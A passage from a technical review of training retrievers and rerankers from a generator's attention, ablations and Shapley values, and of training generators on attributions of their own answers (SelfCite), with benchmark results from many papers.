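Starting from DPR's passages worked best. With a large generator, test accuracy reached 54.4% on Natural Questions and 72.5% on TriviaQA, against 51.4% and 67.6% for the earlier Fusion-in-Decoder system. These were the best published results at the time, but they depended on passage labels, which DPR was trained on. The smaller system, starting from BM25, which needs no labels, scored 48.9% and 67.7%, against 48.2% and 65.0%. On NarrativeQA, whose questions are about whole books and film scripts, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 30.3 to 32.0.

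The choice of loss mattered more than how attention was pooled. After one round of training starting from BM25, the top 20 passages contained an answer for 76.4% of questions with the KL loss. A loss that penalised only wrongly ordered pairs reached about 73.5%, and one that trained the retriever to reproduce the raw attention scores reached 61.2%. Among the pooling rules, taking each passage's highest-scoring token instead of the average did worst, at 72.5%. Averaging over every token of the answer instead of using only the first gave 75.3%.

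### Value vectors, and one network for both jobs

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, y = Σ αₙvₙ, where αₙ is now the weight after the softmax. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.6. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores each token by αₙ‖vₙ‖, the length of the vector it adds, and reports slightly stronger results than with the raw scores. This corrects for tokens that receive high attention weights but carry little information. It still counts contributions that cancel each other out or that later layers do not use. The Atlas model itself uses a loss based on the answer's probability, which was more stable, although the losses compared gave similar results.

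*Retrieval as Attention* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) removed the separate retriever. Its system, ReAtt, is a single T5 whose first 12 encoder layers process questions and passages separately, so it can store the passage vectors in advance. The retrieval score comes from the next layer's attention between the question's tokens and a passage's tokens. The system takes each question token's highest attention score for any token in the passage, then averages these scores.

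Without training, this attention was a poor retriever. It found an answer in its top ten for 43.5% of questions, against 55.5% for BM25. Jiang and colleagues then trained it with a KL loss to match the decoder's attention, alongside the usual loss on answers:

L = L(answer) + 8 × KL( decoder attention ‖ retrieval attention )

On Natural Questions, ReAtt's top passage contained an answer 55.8% of the time, against 49.4% for Izacard and Grave's retriever. ReAtt's answers were about as accurate, at 54.7% against 54.4%, with a somewhat smaller generator. ReAtt stores a vector for every token of every passage, so its index is larger and its search is slower.

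In shorter runs, Jiang and colleagues tested what the distillation loss contributed. Removing it cut the share of top passages with an answer from 41.9% to 21.7%, but the share of exact answers fell only from 46.3% to 46.0%. A generator that reads 100 passages can often find the right one wherever it ranks. Raising the weight of the distillation loss from 1 to 16 increased the share of top passages with an answer from 37.4% to 42.0%, but lowered answer accuracy from 47.3% to 45.5%. They blocked the loss from directly changing the decoder's attention, which the retriever was trained to match, so the model could not lower the loss that way. But the retrieval layers are also the generator's early layers, so training the retriever changes the generator as well.

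### When distillation fails

Most current language models have no separate encoder and process the question and passages as one continuous text. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, tested attention distillation on Falcon-1B, one such model, with five passages per question. In the successful runs, they first trained the generator to answer questions while keeping the retriever fixed, then trained the retriever on the generator's attention. In the failed runs, they trained both together from the start.

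| Stage | Natural Questions: passages with an answer | Natural Questions: exact answers | TriviaQA: passages with an answer | TriviaQA: exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator, original retriever | 39.1% | 31.8% | 51.6% | 44.6% |
| The same generator, after distillation | 64.5% | 35.2% | 64.3% | 54.6% |
| Both trained together from the start | 3.0% | 27.2% | 2.2% | 30.6% |

Training the retriever and generator together made the retriever almost useless, yet answer accuracy on Natural Questions was only 4.5 points lower than with the original retriever. If 3% of the retrieved passages contained an answer, at most 15% of questions can have had such a passage among the five retrieved for them. The generator answered 27.2% of questions correctly, so it must have answered at least 12% without such a passage, presumably from memory. A developer who measured only answer accuracy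 could have missed the retriever's failure.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the untrained generator's low-quality attention. In the failed runs, the two models also changed together, so bad labels could lead to bad passages, which would make the generator a worse teacher. The experiment does not separate these causes, but training the generator first avoids both.

They also propose two warning signs for developers to check during training. The first is low attention to the tokens closest in meaning to the correct answer. On Natural Questions, average attention to the closest 5% of tokens was 0.017 in the failed run, compared with 0.052 for the trained generator and 0.066 after successful distillation. The second is low attention to tokens that resemble the question's nouns, or a correlation of 0.3 or less between attention and the degree of resemblance.

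Li and colleagues' figures show that neither sign is reliable alone. In the failed TriviaQA run, attention to answer-like tokens was slightly higher than in the original Falcon-1B (0.035 against 0.032). On Natural Questions, the correlation for the closest 5% of question-related tokens fell from 0.333 to 0.225 during the successful distillation, which would have wrongly suggested failure. The signs also held only partly for Atlas, and Li and colleagues did not test models much larger than a billion parameters. Even a good score shows only that attention falls on relevant words, and the generator may still have answered from memory.

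A generator's attention also depends on the passages it was trained on. In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) trained generators on ten passages per question, of which either one or three were relevant, and tested them on the same inputs. When three of ten test passages were relevant, the generator trained with one relevant passage gave those three 56.3% of its attention in one of the upper layers, compared with 47.4% for the generator trained with three. With 57 irrelevant passages instead of seven, the shares were 21.8% and 11.3%. In Izacard and Grave's cycle, a better retriever gives the next generator better passages, so the next set of labels may be less selective. This could be one reason their BM25 run got slightly worse in the third round.

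### Position bias, and how AttnComp cleans its labels

The order of the passages makes no difference in Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each one separately, but it matters a great deal in a single continuous prompt. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes how models tend to give too much attention to documents near the beginning or end. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues measured the effect of order in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) by shuffling the documents and comparing the attention scores. The rank correlation between the scores in different orders, which would be 1 if order made no difference, was between 0.18 and 0.29 for three models and two datasets.

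If, in the earlier example, C came last in the prompt and that position added 1.5 to its attention score, the target would change from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.51, 0.19, 0.31). The retriever would then learn to rank C, the nightlife passage, above B. Because the retriever has no information about a passage's position in the prompt, training links the extra attention to the passage's content. If the prompt lists passages in order of rank, a bias towards the first position also reinforces the retriever's existing ranking.

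A common correction is to run the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the second set of scores from the first. In Karypis and colleagues' tests, this raised the correlations to between 0.30 and 0.49, so much of the bias remained. The subtraction can also remove useful information. When each prompt included a long description of the user's needs, the second run still contained that description, and the subtraction cut one model's nDCG@10 from 0.578 to 0.275. Leaving the description out of the second run raised the score to 0.825.

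*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) deals with position bias when making the labels. Its filter removes irrelevant documents after retrieval, like a reranker, and does not search the whole collection. The filter consists of the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which stay frozen, and a trainable attention layer built from 16 heads of the fourteenth. It scores each document by adding up the attention from the question, then keeps documents from the highest score down until their total reaches a threshold.

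To label 100 documents for a question, Luo and colleagues shuffled them three times and ran the untrained filter on each order until it removed no more documents. They marked a document as relevant only if it survived all three runs. The generator then tried to answer from the surviving documents alone. They accepted the labels if it succeeded, and discarded the example if it failed but could answer from the full set. If it failed with both sets, they replaced the survivors with random documents and marked the whole set irrelevant. They also reshuffled the documents in every pass through the training data.

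The all-irrelevant examples correct a fault in the original method. Softmax weights over the retrieved passages always add up to one, so even if every passage is useless, the retriever learns to prefer some of them. AttnComp puts an instruction before the documents and learns to direct attention there when nothing is relevant. The amount of attention on the instruction gives a rough measure of how much to trust the answer.

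Across five question sets, Llama's average accuracy was 44.2% with the trained filter and 42.3% with either all 100 documents or an untrained filter that removed just as much text. The filtered text was about a seventeenth of the original length. When another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the answers, accuracy was 43.4% with or without the filter, though the F1 score was higher with it.

The check against the generator catches labels that leave out necessary evidence but misses other errors. Llama answered 23.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents, and HotpotQA also supplied the training questions. On questions like these, almost any set of surviving documents could pass. The check also misses mislabelled duplicates. If A survives and B does not, the generator still answers "Berlin", and B stays labelled as irrelevant.

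### Training the attention itself

Since late 2025, much of the work has been on rerankers that use attention directly as the relevance score. Choosing the right attention heads improves these rerankers considerably. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for most of the reranking performance, and many others added noise. The best heads can also differ between questions, so *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) trains a small model to choose the heads for each question.

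Other methods train the chosen heads. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) uses a contrastive loss to raise the attention on relevant passages. *HeadRank* (2026) applies preference optimisation to pairs of passages with adjacent relevance grades, because attention scores tend to flatten out over long lists. It was trained on 211 queries and achieved the best average result across 14 benchmarks at each of three model sizes.

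In *Re³Rank* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026), a generator first writes its reasoning about the question and the candidate passages. Selected attention heads then score each passage by how much attention it receives from the tokens of this reasoning, which carry more information than the question alone. The 4-billion-parameter version beat the strongest of 11 other rerankers by an average of 3.11 points of NDCG@10, and the 0.6-billion version surpassed rerankers with up to 32 billion parameters. Yan and Murawaki train the writing and the scoring together on the ranking loss. Training therefore favours reasoning that produces good rankings, and this reasoning may not faithfully explain why a passage ranked highly.

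These rerankers use relevance labels to train attention, the reverse of Izacard and Grave's attention distillation, which uses attention as the labels for training a retriever. Once a reranker's heads are trained this way, their attention is a learned relevance score and no longer evidence of what the model would otherwise have drawn on. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) also uses attention to search but takes its training labels from known evidence passages.

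Attention distillation in its original direction is still used inside large language models. According to *StreamKL* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 use it to train a small component that selects which earlier tokens the model will attend to. *SpotAttention* (2026) trains a similar selector with the KL loss alone. Attention is a more suitable target for these selectors, whose job is to predict it, than for a document retriever, which needs to predict which passages will help and can use attention only as a proxy.

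### Does attention measure use?

As the ContextCite tests showed, attention averaged over all heads can be accurate for one model and poor for another. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore treats each head separately. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals from a match report. One head attended to exactly those three numbers, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the text.

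Their method, AT2, gives each head its own weight:

score of source i = Σ over layers and heads of θ(layer, head) × attention on i

AT2 learns the weights θ from random removals, as ContextCite does, but only once per model. For a new answer it needs only the attention the model has already computed, and it matched methods that run many ablations for every example. Attention therefore contains information about what the model uses, but extracting it reliably requires ablation data from that model. AT2's scores would probably be better labels for a retriever than a plain average of attention, at least for generators where the plain average is inaccurate.

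Better weights would not remove every error a retriever can learn from the generator. If the generator relies on an article from 1985 and answers "Bonn", a perfectly faithful score credits that article, and the retriever learns to find more like it. Checking the answer, as Luo and colleagues do, would catch this error, but it would not catch a generator attending to a passage it could answer correctly without.

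A retriever can also inherit the generator's weakness at searching large collections. Yang and Seo (2020), in *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?*, gave DPR's generator between 1 and 2,000 passages per question. Its accuracy peaked at 30 passages and then steadily fell, so the retriever had been filtering out passages that would have misled the generator. They concluded that the two models have different strengths, and distilled the generator's passage rankings into an already trained retriever so that the retriever would keep its strengths.

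Attention distillation also provides no labels for passages that the generator never received. Jiang and colleagues partly filled this gap by adding the passages retrieved for other questions and setting their target attention to zero. Without these extra passages, the share of top results with an answer fell from 41.9% to 38.1%. But the zeros are assumed, and some may be wrong because a passage retrieved for one question may also answer another.

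## Can a retriever learn from the effect of removing documents?

Attention becomes a reliable sign of use only after calibration against ablations, so a developer might skip attention and train the retriever on ablations directly. The developer runs a frozen generator with different passages in the prompt and uses the changes in the probability of the correct answer as labels. Because the labels are based on the correct answer rather than the generator's own, the retriever learns to avoid the article from 1985, which makes "Berlin" less probable, even though the generator relied on that article. The labels then measure how much a passage helps the generator reach the correct answer, which can differ from how much it influenced what the generator wrote.

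### One passage alone, or all the others without it

There are two simple ways to measure a passage's effect. The developer can give the generator that passage alone, or give it the full set with that passage missing. Izacard and colleagues turned both into losses for Atlas. With v(S) for the probability of the correct answer given the passages in S, and N for the full set, the targets for the retriever are

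passage alone: Q(i) = v(i) / Σ v(j), summing over the retrieved passages j

passage removed: Q(i) = [ 1 / v(N without i) ] / Σ [ 1 / v(N without j) ]

In both cases, training minimises KL(Q ‖ P), where P is the retriever's distribution. The second target is a softmax of the leave-one-out scores, measured in log-probabilities. The full set's log-probability is the same for every passage, so it cancels out.

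These measurements fail on opposite kinds of question. In the Berlin example, A and B each contain the answer, so removing either one changes nothing. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several passages. One question adapted from it is "Who wrote the 1996 historical drama in which William Preston appeared?" Passage D names the film, E names its writer and F is irrelevant. Suppose the generator gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when it has both D and E, and 0.2 otherwise.

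| Passages | Target from each passage alone | Target from removal | Shapley values, scaled to add up to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (either A or B is enough) | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| D, E, F (D and E are both needed) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Testing each passage by itself misses evidence that works only in combination with other passages, while removing one passage at a time misses evidence that another passage also provides. The Shapley value accounts for both cases, but it needs many more model runs.

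### REPLUG and the Atlas comparison

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, tested each passage alone. Their method needs only output probabilities, so it works with models that developers can reach only through an API. The retriever finds 20 passages, the generator scores the correct text with each one in turn, and a softmax turns these probabilities into a target:

Q(i) = exp( v(i) / β ) / Σ exp( v(j) / β ), with β = 0.1

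For the Berlin passages, this gives a target of about (0.499, 0.499, 0.001), which is much sharper than the Atlas version. REPLUG also minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(P ‖ Q), which penalises the retriever more for ranking a useless passage highly than for missing a useful one.

Shi and colleagues built the training data from 800,000 stretches of text, each 256 tokens long, rather than from questions. They used the first half of each stretch as the query and the second half as the "answer", and used GPT-3 Curie to score the passages. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the original retriever improved text prediction by just under 5% on average, and the trained retriever improved it by 7.7%.

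Training the retriever helped less with question answering. Codex, another OpenAI model, answered 40.6% of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval, 44.7% with the original retriever and 45.5% with the trained one. On TriviaQA the figures were 73.6%, 76.8% and 77.3%. Most of the improvement on both datasets came from adding retrieval.

Izacard and colleagues compared the losses more directly in the Atlas experiments. They pre-trained a three-billion-parameter generator with each loss, then fine-tuned it on 64 or 1,024 examples of question answering, dialogue and fact checking. The scores are averages over the three tasks.

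| Retriever training during pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (retriever fixed) | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| Each passage alone, weighted-average loss | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Each passage alone, KL loss | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Removal from the full set, KL loss | 43.7 | 50.8 |

The weighted-average loss, called EMDR², maximises log Σ P(i) v(i), much as the original RAG system did. That sum is highest when the retriever puts all its probability on the single best passage.

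Izacard and colleagues found that neither loss was consistently better. On Natural Questions, the alone loss scored 45.0 and the removal loss 41.8 with 64 examples, but with 1,024 examples the removal loss was ahead, at 47.1 to 44.9. They chose the alone loss because it was more stable and took less compute. The removal loss has one theoretical advantage, because the generator reads almost the full set of passages, as it does in normal use.

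With 1,024 examples, a retriever that stayed fixed during pre-training did as well as the trained ones. Izacard and colleagues concluded that pre-training mainly teaches the generator to use passages. Training the retriever mattered more in fine-tuning, where keeping it fixed lowered the average score from 45.7 to 41.1 with 64 examples and from 51.0 to 48.3 with 1,024.

### SCARLet: many removals from a shared context

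In *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xu, Gao and colleagues object to both features of REPLUG's training. They argue that scoring passages one at a time ignores how the passages work together. They also argue that when each training example has its own passages, a retriever trained on several tasks can learn to match topics instead of what each task needs. Their method, SCARLet, addresses the second problem by writing examples for different tasks around the same passages.

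SCARLet builds a shared context by first extracting the people, places and organisations mentioned in an existing training example. It looks up directly related entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and retrieves Wikipedia passages about them. The ten best passages form the context. One context included passages on Deutsche Telekom and the break-up of telephone monopolies. GPT-4o then writes a new input and correct answer for each of six tasks, including question answering, fact checking and dialogue, and filters out faulty examples. It also writes a distractor, a passage that is on topic but useless.

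SCARLet then measures utility much as ContextCite does, using 64 random combinations per example that keep each passage with a probability of 0.5. It records z, the sum of the generator's raw scores (logits) for the tokens of the correct answer, and fits a linear formula by ridge regression:

minimise Σ ( z − α · s )² + λ ‖α‖², summing over the 64 combinations

Here s is a list of ones and zeros that marks which passages were present, with an extra entry for a constant term, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. Each passage's weight α is its utility. If every combination were included and there were no penalty, this weight would equal the average change from adding the passage to each combination of the others. The method therefore accounts for the other passages, within the limits of a linear formula.

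SCARLet clusters the utility scores into high, middle and low groups, discards the middle group, and trains the retriever on the other two with a contrastive loss.

Xu and colleagues compared this attribution method with three others on a benchmark with ten passages per question, a mix of correct, false and irrelevant ones. They used Llama-3-8B as the generator. Each cell gives nDCG for the top passage and for the top five, on a scale of 0 to 100.

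| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 31.5 / 27.3 | 29.1 / 25.8 | 29.9 / 22.2 |
| Gradient times input | 49.9 / 38.8 | 50.6 / 44.6 | 59.1 / 53.4 |
| Generator's own written ranking | 76.3 / 76.8 | 28.4 / 32.2 | 31.9 / 60.0 |
| SCARLet's removals | 93.3 / 83.0 | 78.2 / 84.1 | 91.7 / 85.4 |

Little of this lead comes from using the correct answer. When Xu and colleagues attributed the generator's own answer instead, the top-passage scores were still 92.3, 77.9 and 91.1. But the attention baseline weights all heads equally, so the comparison does not include attention with learned head weights. The benchmark also measures whether a method finds the passages that annotators marked as correct, and it has no independent record of which passages the generator used.

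The trained retrievers improved results on most tasks. The next table shows results with the top three passages when training starts from an existing retriever called BGE. ELI5, the dialogue set and FiQA are scored by word overlap, and the rest by accuracy. The last four rows come from datasets that supplied no training examples.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: BGE | Llama-3-8B: SCARLet | Qwen2.5-3B: BGE | Qwen2.5-3B: SCARLet |
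|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 15.2 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 83.5 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | 8.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | 36.4 | 37.0 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| zs-RE (relations) | 22.7 | 24.4 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 83.3 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 62.3 |
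| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 44.9 | 46.1 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 21.0 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

The 5.4-point gain on HotpotQA with Llama is consistent with the argument for considering passages together. For the William Preston question, BGE ranked the passage with the final step eighth, and SCARLet moved it up to third. Many of the other differences are small for samples of 1,000 test questions. Retrieval can also lower scores. Qwen scored 40.4 on Climate-FEVER without any passages, which was better than with either retriever.

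When both methods started from the Contriever retriever, SCARLet beat REPLUG on eight of the ten datasets with Llama and seven with Qwen. This does not show that better attribution caused the improvement, because SCARLet also uses synthetic examples from GPT-4o, and Xu and colleagues did not train a retriever on the same examples with a different attribution method.

Performance fell on CodeSearchNet, a code-search benchmark, where nDCG@10 dropped from 36.7 to 24.8 for Contriever and from 38.2 to 34.9 for BGE. None of the training tasks involved code, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the small retrievers may have lost some of what they had learned earlier.

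### Shapley values and generator preferences in rerankers

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the value of any set of sentences without running the generator. The network adds up one vector per sentence and converts the total into a number. The reranker estimates each sentence's Shapley value from 50 random orderings of the sentences and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A training loss pushes the Shapley values of supporting sentences at least 0.15 above those of distractors. Human annotators supplied the labels, so these Shapley values describe the small network's estimates, not the behaviour of any generator.

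After the reranker removed about half the text, GPT-5.4 answered 77.4% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 75.6% when Provence, a larger model, did the pruning and 79.1% with the full text. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions, it scored 85.2%, compared with 80.4% for the best competing method and 85.9% with the full text. Better rankings did not always produce better answers. On a third set, MuSiQue, the reranker put a supporting sentence above a distractor about 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competitor. But the versions trained on MuSiQue gave 37.7% to 44.1% exact answers, below Provence's 46.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to labels that mark whole paragraphs as relevant when only one or two sentences are.

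*When Rerankers Work Together* (Chen, Hou and Rui, 2026) later tested whether Shapley training itself helps. It compared two rerankers with the same architecture and relevance labels, one trained on each passage's individual score and the other on Shapley values estimated with ten random orders. On long documents from the NoLiMa benchmark, the reranker trained on individual scores kept the required evidence 86.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the Shapley version. Gemma 3's answer accuracy was 31.5% with the first and 30.3% with the second. Both rerankers score passages individually once deployed, so the Shapley version may be unable to use anything it learned about combinations, but the result gives no reason to prefer Shapley training, which takes more computation.

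Other rerankers learn from the generator's answers. In *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment*, Chang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one on questions about images. They gave a frozen generator one document at a time and labelled the document good if the answer was right and bad if it was wrong. The reranker learned from pairs of good and bad documents. These labels worked better than likelihood-based labels, as in REPLUG, across two datasets, two generators and all three training losses tested. Finding new pairs as the reranker improved raised performance by as much as 2.58 percentage points.

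In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reward a reranker for the quality of the answer its choices produce. They treat reranking as a series of decisions, so the reward can reflect the documents as a group. Their reranker, trained without human relevance labels, outperformed RankZephyr, a strong model that ranks whole lists.

### What ten passages cost

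The most compute-intensive measurement requires 100 times as many generator runs as the least intensive. The table also lists the total number of passages the generator processes, because a prompt with one passage takes much less compute than a prompt with nine.

| Measurement for ten passages | Generator runs | Passages read |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 10 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out, including the full set | 11 | 100 |
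| SCARLet's 64 random combinations | 64 | about 320 |
| Sampled Shapley values with at most ten runs per passage, as in RAG-E | up to 100 | about 500 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | about 500 | 2,750 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 5,120 |

With ten passages, sampling 50 random orders saves only about half the runs of an exact calculation. Sampling is more useful for longer lists. With 20 passages, 50 orders take about 1,000 runs, while the exact calculation takes more than a million. Chen and colleagues could sample 50 orders because each run used a network of three million parameters instead of a language model.

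Sampling also adds noise. With 50 orders, ten passages and values between 0 and 1, the error limit proved by Chen and colleagues guarantees only that every estimate is within about 0.49 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Errors are usually much smaller. In the Berlin example, A contributes either 0.6 or nothing in each order, so the typical error after 50 orders is about 0.04.

Sampling noise can cancel out the theoretical advantage of Shapley values over leave-one-out. In a test that hid five required sentences in a long text, leave-one-out kept all five 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 65.5% for Shapley values estimated from 50 orders. Shapley values needed about 500 orders to match leave-one-out.

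### Duplicates, and answers the generator already knows

Chen and colleagues built an example in which leave-one-out fails. The question is about the current dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences state the new dose of 8 mg, and two name the medical officer responsible. Leave-one-out gave these four sentences scores from −0.1 to 0.1, no better than the scores for sentences about hallway lights and lost access cards. The Shapley values for the same four sentences were between 0.5 and 0.8.

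Shapley values and leave-one-out performed almost equally on ordinary benchmarks. With the same value network, Shapley values ranked a supporting item above a distractor 78.4% of the time on HotpotQA, against 77.9% for leave-one-out, and the gap on MS MARCO was even smaller. Benchmarks may understate the problem, since documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, as Randl and colleagues note.

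Crediting duplicates fairly gives both A and B high labels, but a retriever that scores passages separately will then learn to return both, even when the generator has room for only three passages and also needs a different fact. Only a component that chooses passages as a set can avoid this. *Rank4Gen* (2026) trains such a component by comparing whole ordered sets of documents on the quality of the answers the generator produces from them.

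The generator's memory can also hide a passage's usefulness. If the generator gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 without any passages, adding or removing A can't change that probability much, and every passage gets a score near zero. SCARLet's clustering would still divide these scores into high and low groups, which could turn noise into labels. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) discards any question for which the retrieved passages all lead to right answers or all to wrong ones. This removes the uninformative labels, but the retriever then learns nothing from those questions.

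### Passages that only contain the right words

A passage can make an answer more probable by repeating the answer's words. Passage C, about nightlife, might raise the probability of "Berlin" by mentioning the city a dozen times without stating that Berlin is the capital. In the extreme case, the passage contains the target text. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues kept the documents their training queries came from out of the retrieval collection, and Izacard and colleagues filtered out the passage that the model was learning to reconstruct. These precautions prevent exact copying, but a retrieved passage can still share some of the target's wording.

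Chang and colleagues also point out that likelihood scoring gives the generator the earlier words of the correct answer before testing the next one. A passage can therefore score well even if the generator would never have started that answer. Labels based on the answer the generator writes avoid this problem, and they gave better results, which suggests that the difference matters. But C could still get a good label if the repeated word prompts the generator to answer "Berlin". In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the answers were yes or no or a choice from a short list, so the generator would sometimes have guessed correctly when given a useless document.

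Zhou and Chen combine the two kinds of label to save computation. Before training, they have the generator answer each question with each of 100 documents and record both whether the answer was right and how probable the correct answer was. During training they measure only the probability. A new document counts as good if its probability exceeds that of every document that led to a wrong answer, and as bad if it falls below that of every document that led to a right one. If wrong answers occurred at probabilities up to 0.3 and right ones at probabilities as low as 0.2, a new document at 0.25 gets no label. This middle zone is needed because a higher probability does not always mean a correct answer. The resulting retriever improved accuracy by an average of 5.2% over the original.

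Removing a document from the full set gives some protection that the alone test lacks, because another mention of Berlin in C should add little when A is already in the prompt.

### Do labels from one generator suit another?

REPLUG provides the best evidence that a retriever trained on one model's labels can also help other models. All its labels came from Curie, but the trained retriever helped every model that Shi and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training doubled Curie's improvement from retrieval, from 3.4% to 6.8%. This gain of 3.4 percentage points was within the range for the other seven models, which gained between 1.8 and 5.0, so Curie had no special advantage. All the models came from OpenAI and the task was predicting ordinary text, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

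More recent results are less encouraging. Chen, Hou and Rui gave identical selections of text to Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Adding Provence after their simpler reranker left Gemma's accuracy almost unchanged, at 31.7% against 31.5%, but reduced Llama's from 26.6% to 21.8%. This evidence is indirect because they did not use labels from either generator, but it shows that the best selection can differ between generators. One likely reason is that a passage repeating information a large model has already memorised has little effect on that model's answer, but might improve a smaller model's.

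Zhou and Chen argue that labels often stop working when the generator, task or workflow changes. They therefore relabel documents in the system where the retriever will run, which took less than a day on four GPUs. *Rank4Gen* builds preference pairs for each generator separately and also combines pairs from many generators, so that a single ranking model can adapt to whichever generator it serves. Chen and colleagues prefer labels that do not depend on a generator, arguing that the order of relevance transfers better than any one model's scores. Such labels make the reranker easier to reuse, but they leave out the information about a particular generator that ablation was meant to provide.

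## Can a generator be trained on attributions of its own answers?

A retriever trained on one generator's labels may not suit another generator. Training a generator on attributions of its own answers avoids this problem, but it can change the behaviour that those attributions describe. How much the behaviour can change depends on the method. SelfCite trains only the citations, CTRL-RAG trains the whole response, and Proof-of-Use trains an agent that searches several times before it answers.

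### SelfCite: citations that pass an ablation test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a generator to cite individual sentences from a long document. The generator writes a statement r, followed by the numbers of the sentences it cites. Write C for all the sentences in the document and E for the cited ones. The reward adds two changes in the log-probability of the same statement:

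probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences. The hold is high if the cited sentences alone keep it likely. When the two are added, the term for the full document cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

In the Berlin example, where A and B each name the capital and C is about nightlife, the rewards are as follows:

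| Cited sentences | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.39 |

The reward ranks the useless citation last, whereas leave-one-out gave all three sentences a score of zero. But citing A alone earns a lower reward than citing both copies, even though A is a good source. Adding C to the list doesn't lower the reward, because the formula has no penalty for long citations. In a real document, though, an irrelevant sentence might distract the generator and lower the reward slightly.

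The simplest use of this reward is best-of-N selection, which needs no training. The generator writes its answer, samples ten citation lists for each statement, and keeps the list with the highest reward. On average, only 4.8 of the ten lists were distinct. Chuang and colleagues exclude any list whose cited text exceeds 384 tokens, unless it cites a single sentence. Selection changes only the citations, so it doesn't affect the correctness of the answers.

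Preference optimisation teaches the generator to write the better citations directly. For each of 2,000 questions, Chuang and colleagues paired the generator's own answer, as the worse example, with the same answer carrying the selected citations. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that saves memory by omitting the frozen reference copy. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, so the generator could have learned to cite more sentences instead of better ones. To prevent this, the researchers used length balancing, which adds random nearby sentences to the worse example's citations until both examples cite the same number, or removes some if the worse example already cites more. The table gives citation F1 on HotpotQA and the average citation length over all five datasets in the benchmark.

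| Training | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 pairs, with length balancing | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 2,000 pairs, without length balancing | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 8,000 pairs, with length balancing | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without length balancing, training made the citations worse. Even with balancing, training on four times as much data removed nearly all of the improvement and made citations more than twice their original length. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reference copy, which would have limited how far the generator could drift from the data.

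The full benchmark, LongBench-Cite, covers question answering and summarisation. The starting model, LongCite-8B, had already learned to cite from annotated examples and had an average F1 of 73.8. Best-of-N selection raised this to 77.5, preference optimisation to 77.9, and the two together to 79.1. ContextCite reached 68.9 with 256 ablations per answer, although it explained a different version of the model. Anthropic's commercial citation service, which runs on a much larger model, scored 81.3. Both parts of the reward contributed. On HotpotQA, F1 was 66.6 when selecting by the drop alone, 67.0 by the hold alone, and 68.8 by their sum. Always selecting the longest list gave 65.1. Preference optimisation barely changed answer correctness, which went from 69.6 to 69.8.

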